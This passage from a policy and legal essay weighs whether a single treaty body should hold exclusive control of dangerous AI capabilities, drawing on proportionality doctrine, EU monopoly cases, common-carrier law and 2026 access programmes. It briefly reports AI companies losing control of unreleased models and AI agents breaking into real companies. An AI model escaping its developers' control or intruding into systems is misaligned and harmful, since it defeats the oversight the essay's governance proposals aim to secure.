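The necessity step is easier to pass than it sounds, because a measure fails only if a milder one would be equally effective. If a dozen licensed firms would be even slightly less safe than one Office, the monopoly passes. The judge considers licensing again at the fourth step, when asking whether a little extra safety is worth a much greater restriction.

Barak used this reasoning as a judge in the 2004 Beit Sourik case, which concerned the route of Israel's separation barrier near Jerusalem. He accepted the army's view that no other route would give as much security. He still ruled much of the route unlawful, because a different route would be nearly as secure and do far less harm to Palestinian farmers.

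American courts use *strict scrutiny* when a law restricts a fundamental right such as free speech. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and, in speech cases, that it has chosen the least restrictive means. A court that finds no milder alternative need not then ask, as a separate fourth step, whether the gain is worth the loss. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in practice confined sexually explicit cable channels to late-night hours, because households could already ask their cable company to block the channels and the government had not proved that this would fail.

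A security firm that had only lost business to the Office probably could not invoke strict scrutiny, because American courts uphold ordinary economic laws that have any rational basis. In the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873), the Supreme Court upheld a 25-year monopoly on slaughtering animals in New Orleans, which Louisiana had defended on health grounds. To get strict scrutiny, the firm would have to persuade a court that running a model or publishing its weights is speech, a question American courts have not settled.

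### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to make the fourth step more exact. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), he compares the right that a law restricts with the interest that it protects. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂),

where 1 stands for the right and 2 for the protected interest. I₁ is how seriously the law interferes with the right, and I₂ is how seriously the protected interest would suffer without the law. Each is 1 for light, 2 for moderate or 4 for serious. A is the importance of the right or interest in the abstract, and often cancels out. R discounts for uncertain evidence: it is 1 if the factual claims are reliable, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. If W is above 1, the right prevails. If it is below 1, the law stands. At exactly 1, the legislature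 may choose.

Alexy's standard example is the health warning on cigarette packets. It interferes lightly with the tobacco companies' freedom (1) and addresses a serious danger (4), so W is ¼ and the law easily passes.

The values in the next table are invented to show how the formula would treat exclusive control of an AI capability. Interference is rated serious for flaw-finding, because much software work relies on that skill, and light for pathogen design, because few people need it. R₂ is the strength of the evidence that the monopoly would prevent harm that milder measures would not.

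| Invented case | Right: I₁ × A₁ × R₁ | Protection: I₂ × A₂ × R₂ | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw-finding, plausible evidence | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 × ½ = 2 | 2 | Monopoly fails |
| The same, with safety given double abstract weight | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 2 × ½ = 4 | 1 | Legislature may choose |
| Pathogen design, plausible evidence | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 × 1 × ½ = 2 | ½ | Monopoly stands |
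| The same, with weak evidence | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 × 1 × ¼ = 1 | 1 | Legislature may choose |

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that judges have no rational standard for this kind of weighing. Alexy replied that people can at least agree that a printed warning is a light burden and that smoking is a serious danger to health. That is true of cigarettes, but people disagree much more about how serious it is to lose access to a flaw-finding model.

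When the danger is a catastrophe, the choice of scale may also decide the case. With only three grades, fifty deaths and the end of civilisation might both score 4. Alexy also describes a nine-grade scale that runs from 1 to 256. A catastrophe that scores 256 and gets the heaviest discount for weak evidence still counts for 64, enough to outweigh most restrictions. The formula is most useful for showing where people disagree, for example about the evidence rather than the value of safety.

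### Sweden's alcohol shops

Sweden gives a state company, Systembolaget, the exclusive right to sell wine, spirits and strong beer in shops. On 1 January 1995, the day Sweden joined the EU, a grocer named Harry Franzén sold wine without a licence. He argued at his trial that the monopoly broke EU law. In *Franzén* (1997), the European Court of Justice upheld the monopoly because its shops did not discriminate against foreign producers. The Court did not ask whether licensed private shops would protect public health equally well.

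The Court was stricter about the rules around the monopoly. Anyone who wanted to import alcohol for sale needed a producer's or wholesaler's licence, which required storage facilities and high fees. It found that Sweden had not shown that these rules were proportionate, or that less restrictive ones would have failed.

In *Rosengren* (2007), Klas Rosengren and several other Swedes had ordered Spanish wine by mail, and customs officers seized it. Swedish law allowed private customers to order foreign alcohol only through Systembolaget. The government said the import ban protected young people, but the ban applied to adults too. The Court suggested that buyers could instead sign a declaration of their age and face punishment for lying. It also doubted that the ban did much to reduce drinking, since Systembolaget would generally order the same bottles for anyone who asked.

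### Germany's betting monopoly

The German states had a monopoly on sports betting, which they defended as a way to fight addiction. In *Stoß* (2010), the Court of Justice accepted that a government seeking an especially high level of protection may prefer a monopoly to licensed bookmakers, but said the government must pursue that aim consistently. German judges could find the monopoly unjustified if its operators advertised to raise revenue while the authorities let private firms expand casinos and slot machines, which are more addictive than sports betting.

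The judgment also held that a state does not need to have a study proving proportionality when it adopts the monopoly, and that a monopoly is not unlawful merely because foreign websites are hard to stop. *Carmen Media*, decided on the same day, repeated the demand for consistency in a case about an online bookmaker from Gibraltar. It added that a government that requires permission in advance must base its decisions on objective criteria that applicants can know beforehand. The German states later began licensing private bookmakers.

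These cases suggest four tests for the Vulnerability Office:

- Its purpose must be to prevent harm. A monopoly meant to help one country's AI companies would fail.
- It must treat outsiders equally, including foreign software makers and customers.
- Each rule around it needs its own justification. If the Office would run a certain search for any hospital that asked, a ban on buying the same search abroad would look much like Sweden's ban on importing wine.
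- Governments must not promote or tolerate the same danger elsewhere.

The Office would have the most trouble showing that its restrictions were consistent. Its member states' intelligence agencies would want to keep using software flaws, and OpenAI's general-purpose Astra is nearly as good at finding them as the specialised GPT-6 Cyber. A treaty that restricted security firms but allowed both Astra and the agencies' use of flaws would be inconsistent in the same way as a law that created a betting monopoly but permitted slot machines.

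The judgments are only a guide. They interpret EU trade rules, which would not bind a treaty body with members outside the EU. The judges also had decades of evidence about drinking and gambling, whereas the evidence about AI is recent and changes quickly.

### Reporting and audits

Six milder measures could replace exclusive control or reduce the need for it. In rough order from lightest to heaviest, they are incident reporting, audits, liability, identity-checked access, safeguards built into the models, and licensing several holders. Safeguards are heavier than identity checks because they can block harmless requests from any customer, while identity checks affect only people who want the most dangerous versions.

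Reporting requirements leave everyone free to use the technology. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, the Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would cover dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards and loss of control over AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

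A report usually comes after something has gone wrong, and a poor definition of "incident" can leave some cases out altogether. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how an incident without physical damage could escape the Act's reporting duty. European Commission guidelines extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. Companies may also withhold information. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

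Auditors with enough access can find a danger before it causes harm. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls and independent auditors. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary, sets no detailed standards for the audits and does not name the auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* supports the arrangement because companies can choose auditors who have no government licence, but companies may use that freedom to choose lenient auditors.

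Stronger proposals would put the auditors under public control. The Frontier Act would have the Commerce Department license outside assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (*Just Security*, 2026) that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

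*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal that names no author or organisation, would place teams of federal examiners inside the leading companies to review safeguards while developers build the models. Government agencies would first define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, based on the categories used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Each level would have its own required protections, and the agencies would publish the levels within six months.

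This scheme tries to match the restriction to the danger, as proportionality requires, and it leaves the models with the companies. But it depends on tests to place a model at the right level, and those are still unreliable. And even a good examiner inside OpenAI can't see what someone is doing with an open-weight model at home.

### Liability

Liability lets a company decide how to prevent harm but makes it pay for harm it fails to prevent. Amodei's plan, published on 30 November, would keep companies liable for harm under existing law even if they followed the new safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The unsigned November framework would penalise defence contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks. According to the framework, legal protections written for ordinary weapons may now shield AI companies.

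Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that insurance and compensation work only if someone can pay for the harm. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, 2,000 times the $1 billion in damage that several bills treat as catastrophic. A company that size could pay for a very bad cyberattack, though a small developer could not. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic that killed millions, and shareholders can lose only what they invested. Liability is therefore a much better substitute for exclusive control when the capability is finding software flaws than when it is designing pathogens.

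### Identity checks and safeguards

OpenAI's vetting of customers for GPT-6 Cyber is a working example of identity-checked access. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* similarly proposes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access to new models before the public gets it. The campaign group ControlAI would extend the checks to computing power by requiring licensed providers to know who their customers are. These measures miss dishonest insiders, exclude honest people who can't get approval, and do nothing about stolen copies of a model.

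Safeguards are stronger than their reputation suggests when one company controls all access to a model. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says a developer that uses all available protections can make such a model very, though not perfectly, secure against misuse. He expects a major AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve either a poorly protected closed model or an open-weight one.

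His distinction matters for the fifth premise. If the danger comes mainly from careless companies, a law can require them to do what careful ones already do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found large differences between companies and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades cover much more than protection against misuse, but they suggest that binding minimum standards could reduce the danger considerably before a monopoly became necessary.

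Different protections also work together. For illustration, suppose identity checks and safeguards would each stop nine in ten attackers. If their failures are independent, one attacker in a hundred succeeds. But a single theft of the weights would defeat both protections at once, so many more could succeed. A fair test of necessity should therefore compare exclusive control with the best combination of milder measures, including good security for the weights.

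### Several licensed holders

Licensing keeps a capability away from unapproved users but leaves customers a choice of provider. Lawfare points out that governments can license the hardware, the training of a model or its deployment. A licence to deploy unfiltered flaw-finding models would be the closest alternative to the Vulnerability Office.

The American experience of 2026 shows how badly licensing can work without published rules. Dean Ball argues in *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional in June, that the administration had in effect created a licensing system, and that nobody, including officials, knew what a company had to do to qualify. He expected officials to refuse every request for general release until they had a standard. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger a review and keeping the detailed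 tests secret, much as export rules long published the key lengths at which encryption became subject to control. Publishing the thresholds would largely meet the requirement in *Carmen Media* that applicants know the criteria beforehand.

Governments could also give a regulator more choices. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants Congress to create a security review agency with proportionate remedies, so that officials need not rely on emergency orders like the one against Anthropic in June. Third Way would make any decision to block a model temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. Internationally, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a network of public AI safety institutes that would audit large training projects and could pause them. Companies would keep their models under all these plans.

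Licensing still leaves more insiders and more sets of weights to steal than exclusive control does. But neither a licence nor an exclusive right stops someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, which is one of the two main sources of danger that Casper identifies. To stop that person, the Office would need the wider powers over weights, chips and training that a narrow mandate is meant to exclude. If governments were willing to use those powers, they could also use them to protect a licensing system.

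The case for one holder over several depends on the risk from theft and insiders. For pathogen design, avoiding even one theft might be worth the loss of competition, because few people need the capability and the harm could be immense. For finding software flaws, the loss of competition is larger and the harm from theft probably smaller, so a few well-guarded licensed firms seem better.

### Measures worth having anyway

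Fist and colleagues offer a way to choose policies before anyone knows how serious the danger is. They are writing about automated AI research, and look for "low-regret" measures, ones that would be worth having even if the feared risks never appeared. They set five criteria:

1. Target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
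3. Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely.
4. Avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries.
5. Avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

Incident reporting does well on all five criteria. A monopoly on pathogen design could meet the first three, because few people would miss the capability. A monopoly on finding software flaws would probably fail the second and third, because programmers already use such tools every day. Any monopoly has difficulty with the fifth, because it deliberately concentrates a capability.

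A measure can have serious drawbacks and still be right. Fire brigades, for example, sometimes demolish a house to stop a fire. The five criteria suit a period of uncertainty, and Fist and colleagues favour stronger action once automated research crosses a dangerous threshold. They would then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work. That is still much milder than handing the research to a single body.

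### A small chance of catastrophe

Supporters of immediate exclusive control reject starting with milder measures because governments can't learn from a failed measure and try something stronger if the failure means mass death. They also point out that a capability is very hard to take back once it has spread. Representative Greg Casar makes a similar argument for a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that after Amodei proposed slowing AI development, Casar replied that Congress must outlaw "AI too powerful for humans to control".

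A calculation with invented numbers shows why the argument is persuasive. Suppose the best combination of milder measures leaves a yearly chance of catastrophe of two in a thousand, and exclusive control would reduce it to one in a thousand. Trying the milder measures for two years then adds about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, the delay causes 20,000 additional deaths on average. Few people would accept that many deaths just to preserve competition among security firms.

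But the same reasoning applies to the monopoly's own dangers. If its holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of using the capability to seize lasting power, and this would be equally bad, the advantage disappears. Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance when there are risks on every side. A monopoly on pathogen design may still reduce risk overall, because pathogens are poor tools for taking over a government, but a monopoly on automated AI research probably would not.

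The standard cannot be zero risk either. Amodei wrote in November that people can make the risks of AI very small but never remove them completely, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. If a government demanded zero risk, every milder measure would be inadequate, but so would exclusive control, because the sole holder could still have an accident or a theft.

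In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed before scientists had proved that it made human infections harder to treat, but said that regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. By that standard, governments could restrict flaw-finding models today, because AI agents have already broken into real companies. An exclusive right would still have to pass the later steps of the test.

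### Who has to prove what

The American proposals of 2026 place the burden of proof on different parties. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge to do so, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would have to be foreseeable, near-term and greater than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the level that Ackerman criticised. *The Frontier Act* (2026) uses the same figures but requires a "foreseeable and material" risk.

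Senators have discussed putting more of the burden on companies. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Amodei's November plan would similarly let the government stop a company from training or using a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. California's advisers would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

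A government can reasonably require a developer to show that its safeguards work, because the developer has the model, the test results and the records of what users did. Failure to show this would justify repairs or a temporary block, but it would not show that one body should have the capability permanently and that every other developer, however careful, should lose it. To justify an exclusive right, a government should have to show separately that a well-run licensing system would leave a serious danger and that a monopoly would remove much of it. Alexy's rule supports this division of the burden of proof: the more serious an interference with a right, the more certain its factual basis must be.

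The strongest objection is that the government may never get such evidence in time. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while late ones may leave people exposed. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, addresses this by requiring companies to disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and letting public bodies check it.

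A law requiring reports and audits can run alongside stronger measures, so a government that fears an imminent attack can block a model for a few weeks while it collects evidence. A government has less excuse for creating a ten-year monopoly without first requiring reports and audits, because a court could use them to judge whether the monopoly was necessary.

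## Duties to serve all who qualify

The sixth premise is that rules can constrain the holder of a narrow monopoly. The access duty matters most to the Vulnerability Office's customers, because they have no other provider. English and American law have long required some sole suppliers, such as ferry and dock operators, to serve the public on fair terms.

### Ferries, docks and grain

In the seventeenth century the English judge Matthew Hale wrote that the operator of a public ferry must run it on time, keep the boat in good order and charge only a reasonable toll. He applied a similar rule to a wharf that every ship in a port had to use, either because it was the only one the Crown had licensed or because nobody had built another.

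*Allnutt v Inglis* (1810) extended the rule to warehouses. Importers could store wine before paying import duty on it, but in London only the London Dock Company had permission to hold such wine. The company claimed it could charge whatever it liked. Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice, agreed that owners can normally set their own prices, but held that an owner who takes the benefit of a monopoly "must, as an equivalent, perform the duty attached to it on reasonable terms".

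In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted both judges at length. Nine firms controlled Chicago's fourteen grain warehouses and agreed their prices every year. The harvest of seven or eight western states had to pass through these warehouses on its way east. An Illinois law of 1871 required the warehouses to get licences, publish their rates each January and charge every customer the same. It also capped the storage price at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. Munn & Scott, fined $100 for operating without a licence, argued that the law took its property without due process.

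The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. It reasoned that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control for as long as they continue that use. The state's lawyer had compared the warehouses to *common carriers*, businesses such as railways that must carry goods or passengers for anyone who pays. American states later imposed similar duties on public utilities, including gas, electricity and telephone companies.

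The Office would have a legal monopoly, as the London Dock Company had, so a duty to charge reasonable prices would suit it well. However, in both cases a court or legislature was controlling a private business. If the holder is a government agency, the government that sets its terms may also want favours from it.

### A competitor's right of access

Competition law offers a second route, called the *essential facilities doctrine*. MCI, a young American telephone company, wanted to sell long-distance calls but needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers. The Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983) reviewed a $1.8 billion judgment against AT&T. The court upheld MCI's claim about the local connections, although it ordered a new trial on damages. Its test has four elements:

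1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor its use.
4. Providing the facility is feasible.

The Supreme Court had already decided similar cases. In *Otter Tail* (1973), a power company refused to sell wholesale electricity to towns that wanted to run their own systems. The Justice Department says the Court found no engineering reason for the refusal and concluded that the company was protecting its monopoly. According to Project DISCO, a technology trade association's blog, people commonly believed before 2004 that the Court had endorsed the doctrine.

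In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine, and it declined to adopt or reject it. The Court worried that forced sharing discourages investment and that courts are bad at setting the terms. It also said the doctrine has no role where a regulator can already compel access.

European law has moved away from requiring companies to serve their rivals. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said he could succeed only if the service was indispensable, the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from him, and the rival had no objective justification for refusing. The network was not indispensable because he could still deliver papers by post or sell them in shops.

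The *Android Auto* judgment (2025) relaxed this test for platforms that a company builds for others to use. Google had refused to let an Italian app for finding electric-car chargers work on its in-car system. The Court held that the app's maker did not have to prove the system was indispensable. Google could still refuse if the app would endanger the system's security or if making it work was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to provide what the app needed within a reasonable time, for a fee if appropriate.

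A rival could easily argue that the Office's service is indispensable, even under *Bronner*, because the treaty would make a competing service illegal. The dispute would be about security. But these cases protect competitors, and a hospital does not compete with the Office. The Office also might not be subject to competition law. Shortly after *Trinko*, the Supreme Court held that American antitrust law does not apply to the US Postal Service, and international organisations often have immunity from national courts. The founders should therefore write the access duty into the Office's mandate, where customers can rely on it.

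### Why the Office cannot serve all comers

A common carrier must not pick its customers, but the Vulnerability Office would exist partly to refuse some. If a railway turns away an honest farmer, his grain may rot, whereas carrying a thief's luggage usually does little harm. If the Office searches a bank's software for a criminal, he may empty the accounts. The Office would therefore need a reason to accept each customer, rather than accepting everyone by default as a carrier can.

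Carriers may refuse some passengers and cargo, such as drunks and explosives. A guard can usually recognise a drunk, but a dishonest security firm looks much like an honest one. The Office would therefore need discretion, which carrier law is meant to minimise. An official with the power to refuse untrustworthy firms could also use it against firms that criticise the Office. The Office could not copy Euratom's equal-access rule, because that rule generally ignores what a customer plans to do with the material.

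Most refusals could be mistakes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply and ten of them intend harm. The Office's checks catch nine of the ten but also wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the honest applicants, so about 500 of the 509 organisations refused are honest. If appeals correct four-fifths of those mistakes, 400 more honest organisations gain access, but suppose one of the nine dangerous applicants also wins its appeal.

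That may be a good tradeoff for finding software flaws, if the Office logs every search and can cut off anyone who abuses it. It would be a terrible one for pathogen design, where a single attacker could cause a pandemic, so an access duty there might cover only a few laboratories.

### A duty in five parts

Since the Office can't promise to serve everyone, it should promise to refuse people only for reasons of safety. A workable duty would have five parts:

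1. The Office publishes its eligibility criteria, which cover only the applicant's identity, the systems it wants to search and how well it protects the results.
2. It decides by a deadline and gives reasons for any refusal.
3. A refused applicant can appeal to someone outside the Office.
4. Customers pay the same published price for the same service.
5. The Office does not favour its own business or its member governments.

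Applicants should be able to meet the qualifying criteria by their own efforts. A rule like the IAEA fuel bank's, which can exclude a country over an unresolved complaint, would let a hostile member government block a customer by making an accusation.

Detailed reasons for a refusal might teach an attacker how to pass next time. The Office could name the criterion the applicant failed and show the evidence only to the appeal body. British courts already let security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, see secret evidence on behalf of people who may not see it. This is a poor substitute for answering the evidence oneself, but much better than a refusal with no explanation. During an appeal, the Office could search the applicant's software for flaws itself and report them directly to the software's maker, so that the applicant was not left exposed to attack.

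Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, explain that equal access needs equal pricing because a supplier can otherwise exclude a customer by charging a price the customer cannot pay. But an equal price can still be too high for a small charity. It would be safer for governments to subsidise such customers from a separate fund than to let the Office grant discounts, which it could use to reward its friends.

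The fifth part is the hardest to enforce if the holder has other business. If the Office also sold security software, it could answer competitors' requests a few days late and blame a backlog. A simpler rule would keep the Office out of that market. The Hepburn Act of 1906 similarly stopped American railways from carrying most goods made by companies they had a stake in. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that regulators can see whether a firm is in a forbidden line of business much more easily than they can detect unfair treatment.

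Member governments would also want favours, especially early notice of software flaws that their intelligence agencies could use. The mandate should require the Office to report each flaw to the software's maker first.

### Who got access in 2026

AI companies and the US government decided who could use the most capable hacking models in 2026, and no programme clearly offered all five protections. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 other organisations responsible for critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

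By late May these partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

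Starting with the most widely used code makes sense when access is scarce. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and people to need the most advanced cyber tools. Its roughly 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of them.

Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, is open to applications. The Stack reports that its Blue tier offers general models with some security controls turned off, while Red offers a model trained for security work, including attacks on a customer's own systems. OpenAI says customers may search only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* adds that applicants must share extensive personal information. This process is closer to a published rule than Glasswing's selection is, though OpenAI still judges the applications itself.

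In late June OpenAI said that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20, whom OpenAI did not name, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that officials were choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

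On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's June order called for. It collects reports of flaws, checks them, decides which are most urgent and coordinates repairs. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), a White House official told CNN that Gold Eagle should also stop companies from duplicating each other's searches. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it with companies that the White House declined to name.

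Anyone can report a flaw to Gold Eagle, even anonymously, through a website operated with Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. This is the nearest thing to open access in the American system, but it lets people report flaws, not use the models that find them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would manage it day to day or how it would protect the data, though a list of unrepaired flaws in American infrastructure would be very valuable to a thief.

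Three days later CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the White House was now choosing who could use new frontier models (reproduced in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving recipients. A White House official denied that it approves releases and said that decisions about their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

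The denial is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, though it may be true in the narrow sense that no law forced OpenAI to agree. The claim about Gold Eagle has less support. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* describes the clearinghouse as voluntary and treats the government's framework for early access to models as separate.

| Programme | Who got access | Rule | Who was left out |
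|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, by June | About 200 organisations | Anthropic chose them by the harm an attack on their code could do | Most organisations that need the tools |
| Daybreak | Approved companies, researchers and government agencies | Application, identity checks, authorised defensive work | Anyone OpenAI turned down |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, late June | About 20 unnamed customers | Government approval | Everyone else, at first |
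| Gold Eagle | Anyone, to report a flaw | Voluntary participation | Nobody gets a right to use a model |

### A hospital, an ally and a competitor

A small rural hospital with no security staff would be an unlikely choice for Glasswing, because an attack on it would not affect 100 million people. It might still benefit if the company that makes its patient-records software were a partner. It could ask OpenAI for subsidised access, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* guarantees neither eligibility nor funding. Even with access, the hospital would need someone to run the tool and understand the results.

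Under the five-part duty, the hospital would have a right to have the Office search for flaws, but not to use the model. Its own weak security would then matter much less, because the Office would send most of its findings to the software's maker. But the duty would not get the hospital's computers repaired. Anthropic says that checking and fixing flaws now slows security work more than finding them does, and a hospital without technicians may leave a patch uninstalled for months.

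Allied cyber agencies benefited in 2026 when an American company chose to help them. OpenAI lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, and agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access, and Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. The Polish team found six flaws in widely used router software, and the maker fixed them. In November, ENISA and its sister body CERT-EU reviewed 27 software projects using models from OpenAI and others. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws from the review and confirmed 95 per cent of them. OpenAI is advertising its product, but the published fixes show that some of the benefit was real.

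None of these agencies had a right to the service, and Washington had shown with its order of 12 June that it could cut off foreigners within hours. Allies that belonged to the Office could enforce the access duty under the treaty, but other allies would still depend on goodwill. The Office would also have to check that a cyber agency was not passing flaws to colleagues who attack foreign networks. It could require the agency to let the Office report every flaw to the software's maker, which an agency interested only in defence should accept.

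A rival AI company is the hardest customer to decide on. It has plenty of software to protect, and Anthropic included Google and Microsoft in Glasswing although both develop AI. But a rival might also train its own model on the answers or build a competing service on them. OpenAI tells Daybreak users not to give third parties access or put the tools into products for their own customers. OpenAI says it lets some security companies build products with its models if it decides that they are "a good fit" for its partner programme. A sole holder with products of its own could use such a rule to keep out competitors.

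The Office should search the rival's software on the same terms as a bank's, but it could limit the volume of detailed answers and refuse to hand over the model weights. These limits should apply to every customer, so that the Office cannot invent a security reason to restrict one competitor.

### Treating AI companies as utilities

Narechania and Sitaraman would extend duties like these to much of the AI industry. They divide it into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. New applications appear all the time, but a few companies control the layers beneath them, including three that dominate cloud computing. Those companies can raise prices, copy their customers' products or favour their own. Narechania and Sitaraman want the rules in place before harm occurs, because antitrust cases usually come afterwards and a company that has had years to grow can resist regulation.

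Their proposals draw on the law of railways, telephones and power grids. One would bar cloud companies from selling AI models or applications, so that they have no products of their own to favour. An alternative would require chip designers, cloud companies and model developers to serve customers equally at public prices, which regulators might sometimes set. They don't expect open models to solve the problem, since those models still run on the dominant companies' chips and cloud services.

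This argument doesn't depend on AI being dangerous, and it concerns monopolies that exist without a treaty. It applies even more strongly to the Office, whose customers would have no prospect of a new competitor. But the proposed duty is to serve nearly everyone, with occasional exceptions for security, while every application to the Office would raise security concerns.

One objection is *capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Chakravorti raises a version of this worry in the title of his 2024 essay, *What if Regulation Makes the AI Monopoly Worse?* Established companies know more about their technology than officials do and can afford compliance more easily than newcomers can. American airline regulation is a discouraging precedent, because the federal regulator admitted no new major airline in the forty years before Congress deregulated the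 industry in 1978. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that rules can create barriers to newcomers and argue that policymakers should weigh this drawback against the benefits.

In the Office's case, the treaty keeps every newcomer out from the start, so capture would more likely affect the eligibility criteria. Large security firms could lobby for requirements that small firms cannot meet, such as an expensive certified data centre, and describe them as precautions. An outside appeal body would catch some of this only if it could strike down criteria as well as correct mistakes in applying them.

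Another objection is that a duty to share slows innovation. The Supreme Court argued in *Trinko* that a company has less reason to build something if it must share it at a price set by somebody else. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that concentration may already be holding back the companies that use AI, and that a cloud company confined to cloud services would have to improve them to grow. Their reply seems right for cloud computing, which has many customers with ideas of their own. It is less reassuring for flaw-finding, where most progress comes from better models. If the Office stopped improving its model, an access duty would give everyone equal use of an outdated model.

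The last objection is that wide access is a security risk. If one approved organisation in 10,000 has an employee who will misuse the model, there is about a 2 per cent chance that any of Glasswing's 200 partners has one. With 200,000 organisations, about twenty would have one. Anthropic said on 2 June that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards good enough for general release of Mythos-level hacking skills. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later, so either it quickly changed its view of what was safe or it trusted Fable's filters more than that statement suggests.

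The Office could reduce this risk by offering several services with different criteria. It could give patches to everyone, search a system for any organisation that proved it ran that system, and let only a few experienced security teams direct the unfiltered model themselves. The Office would then have little excuse for refusing an ordinary search, because the customer would have no access to the model. It could be much stricter about the few teams that did have access.

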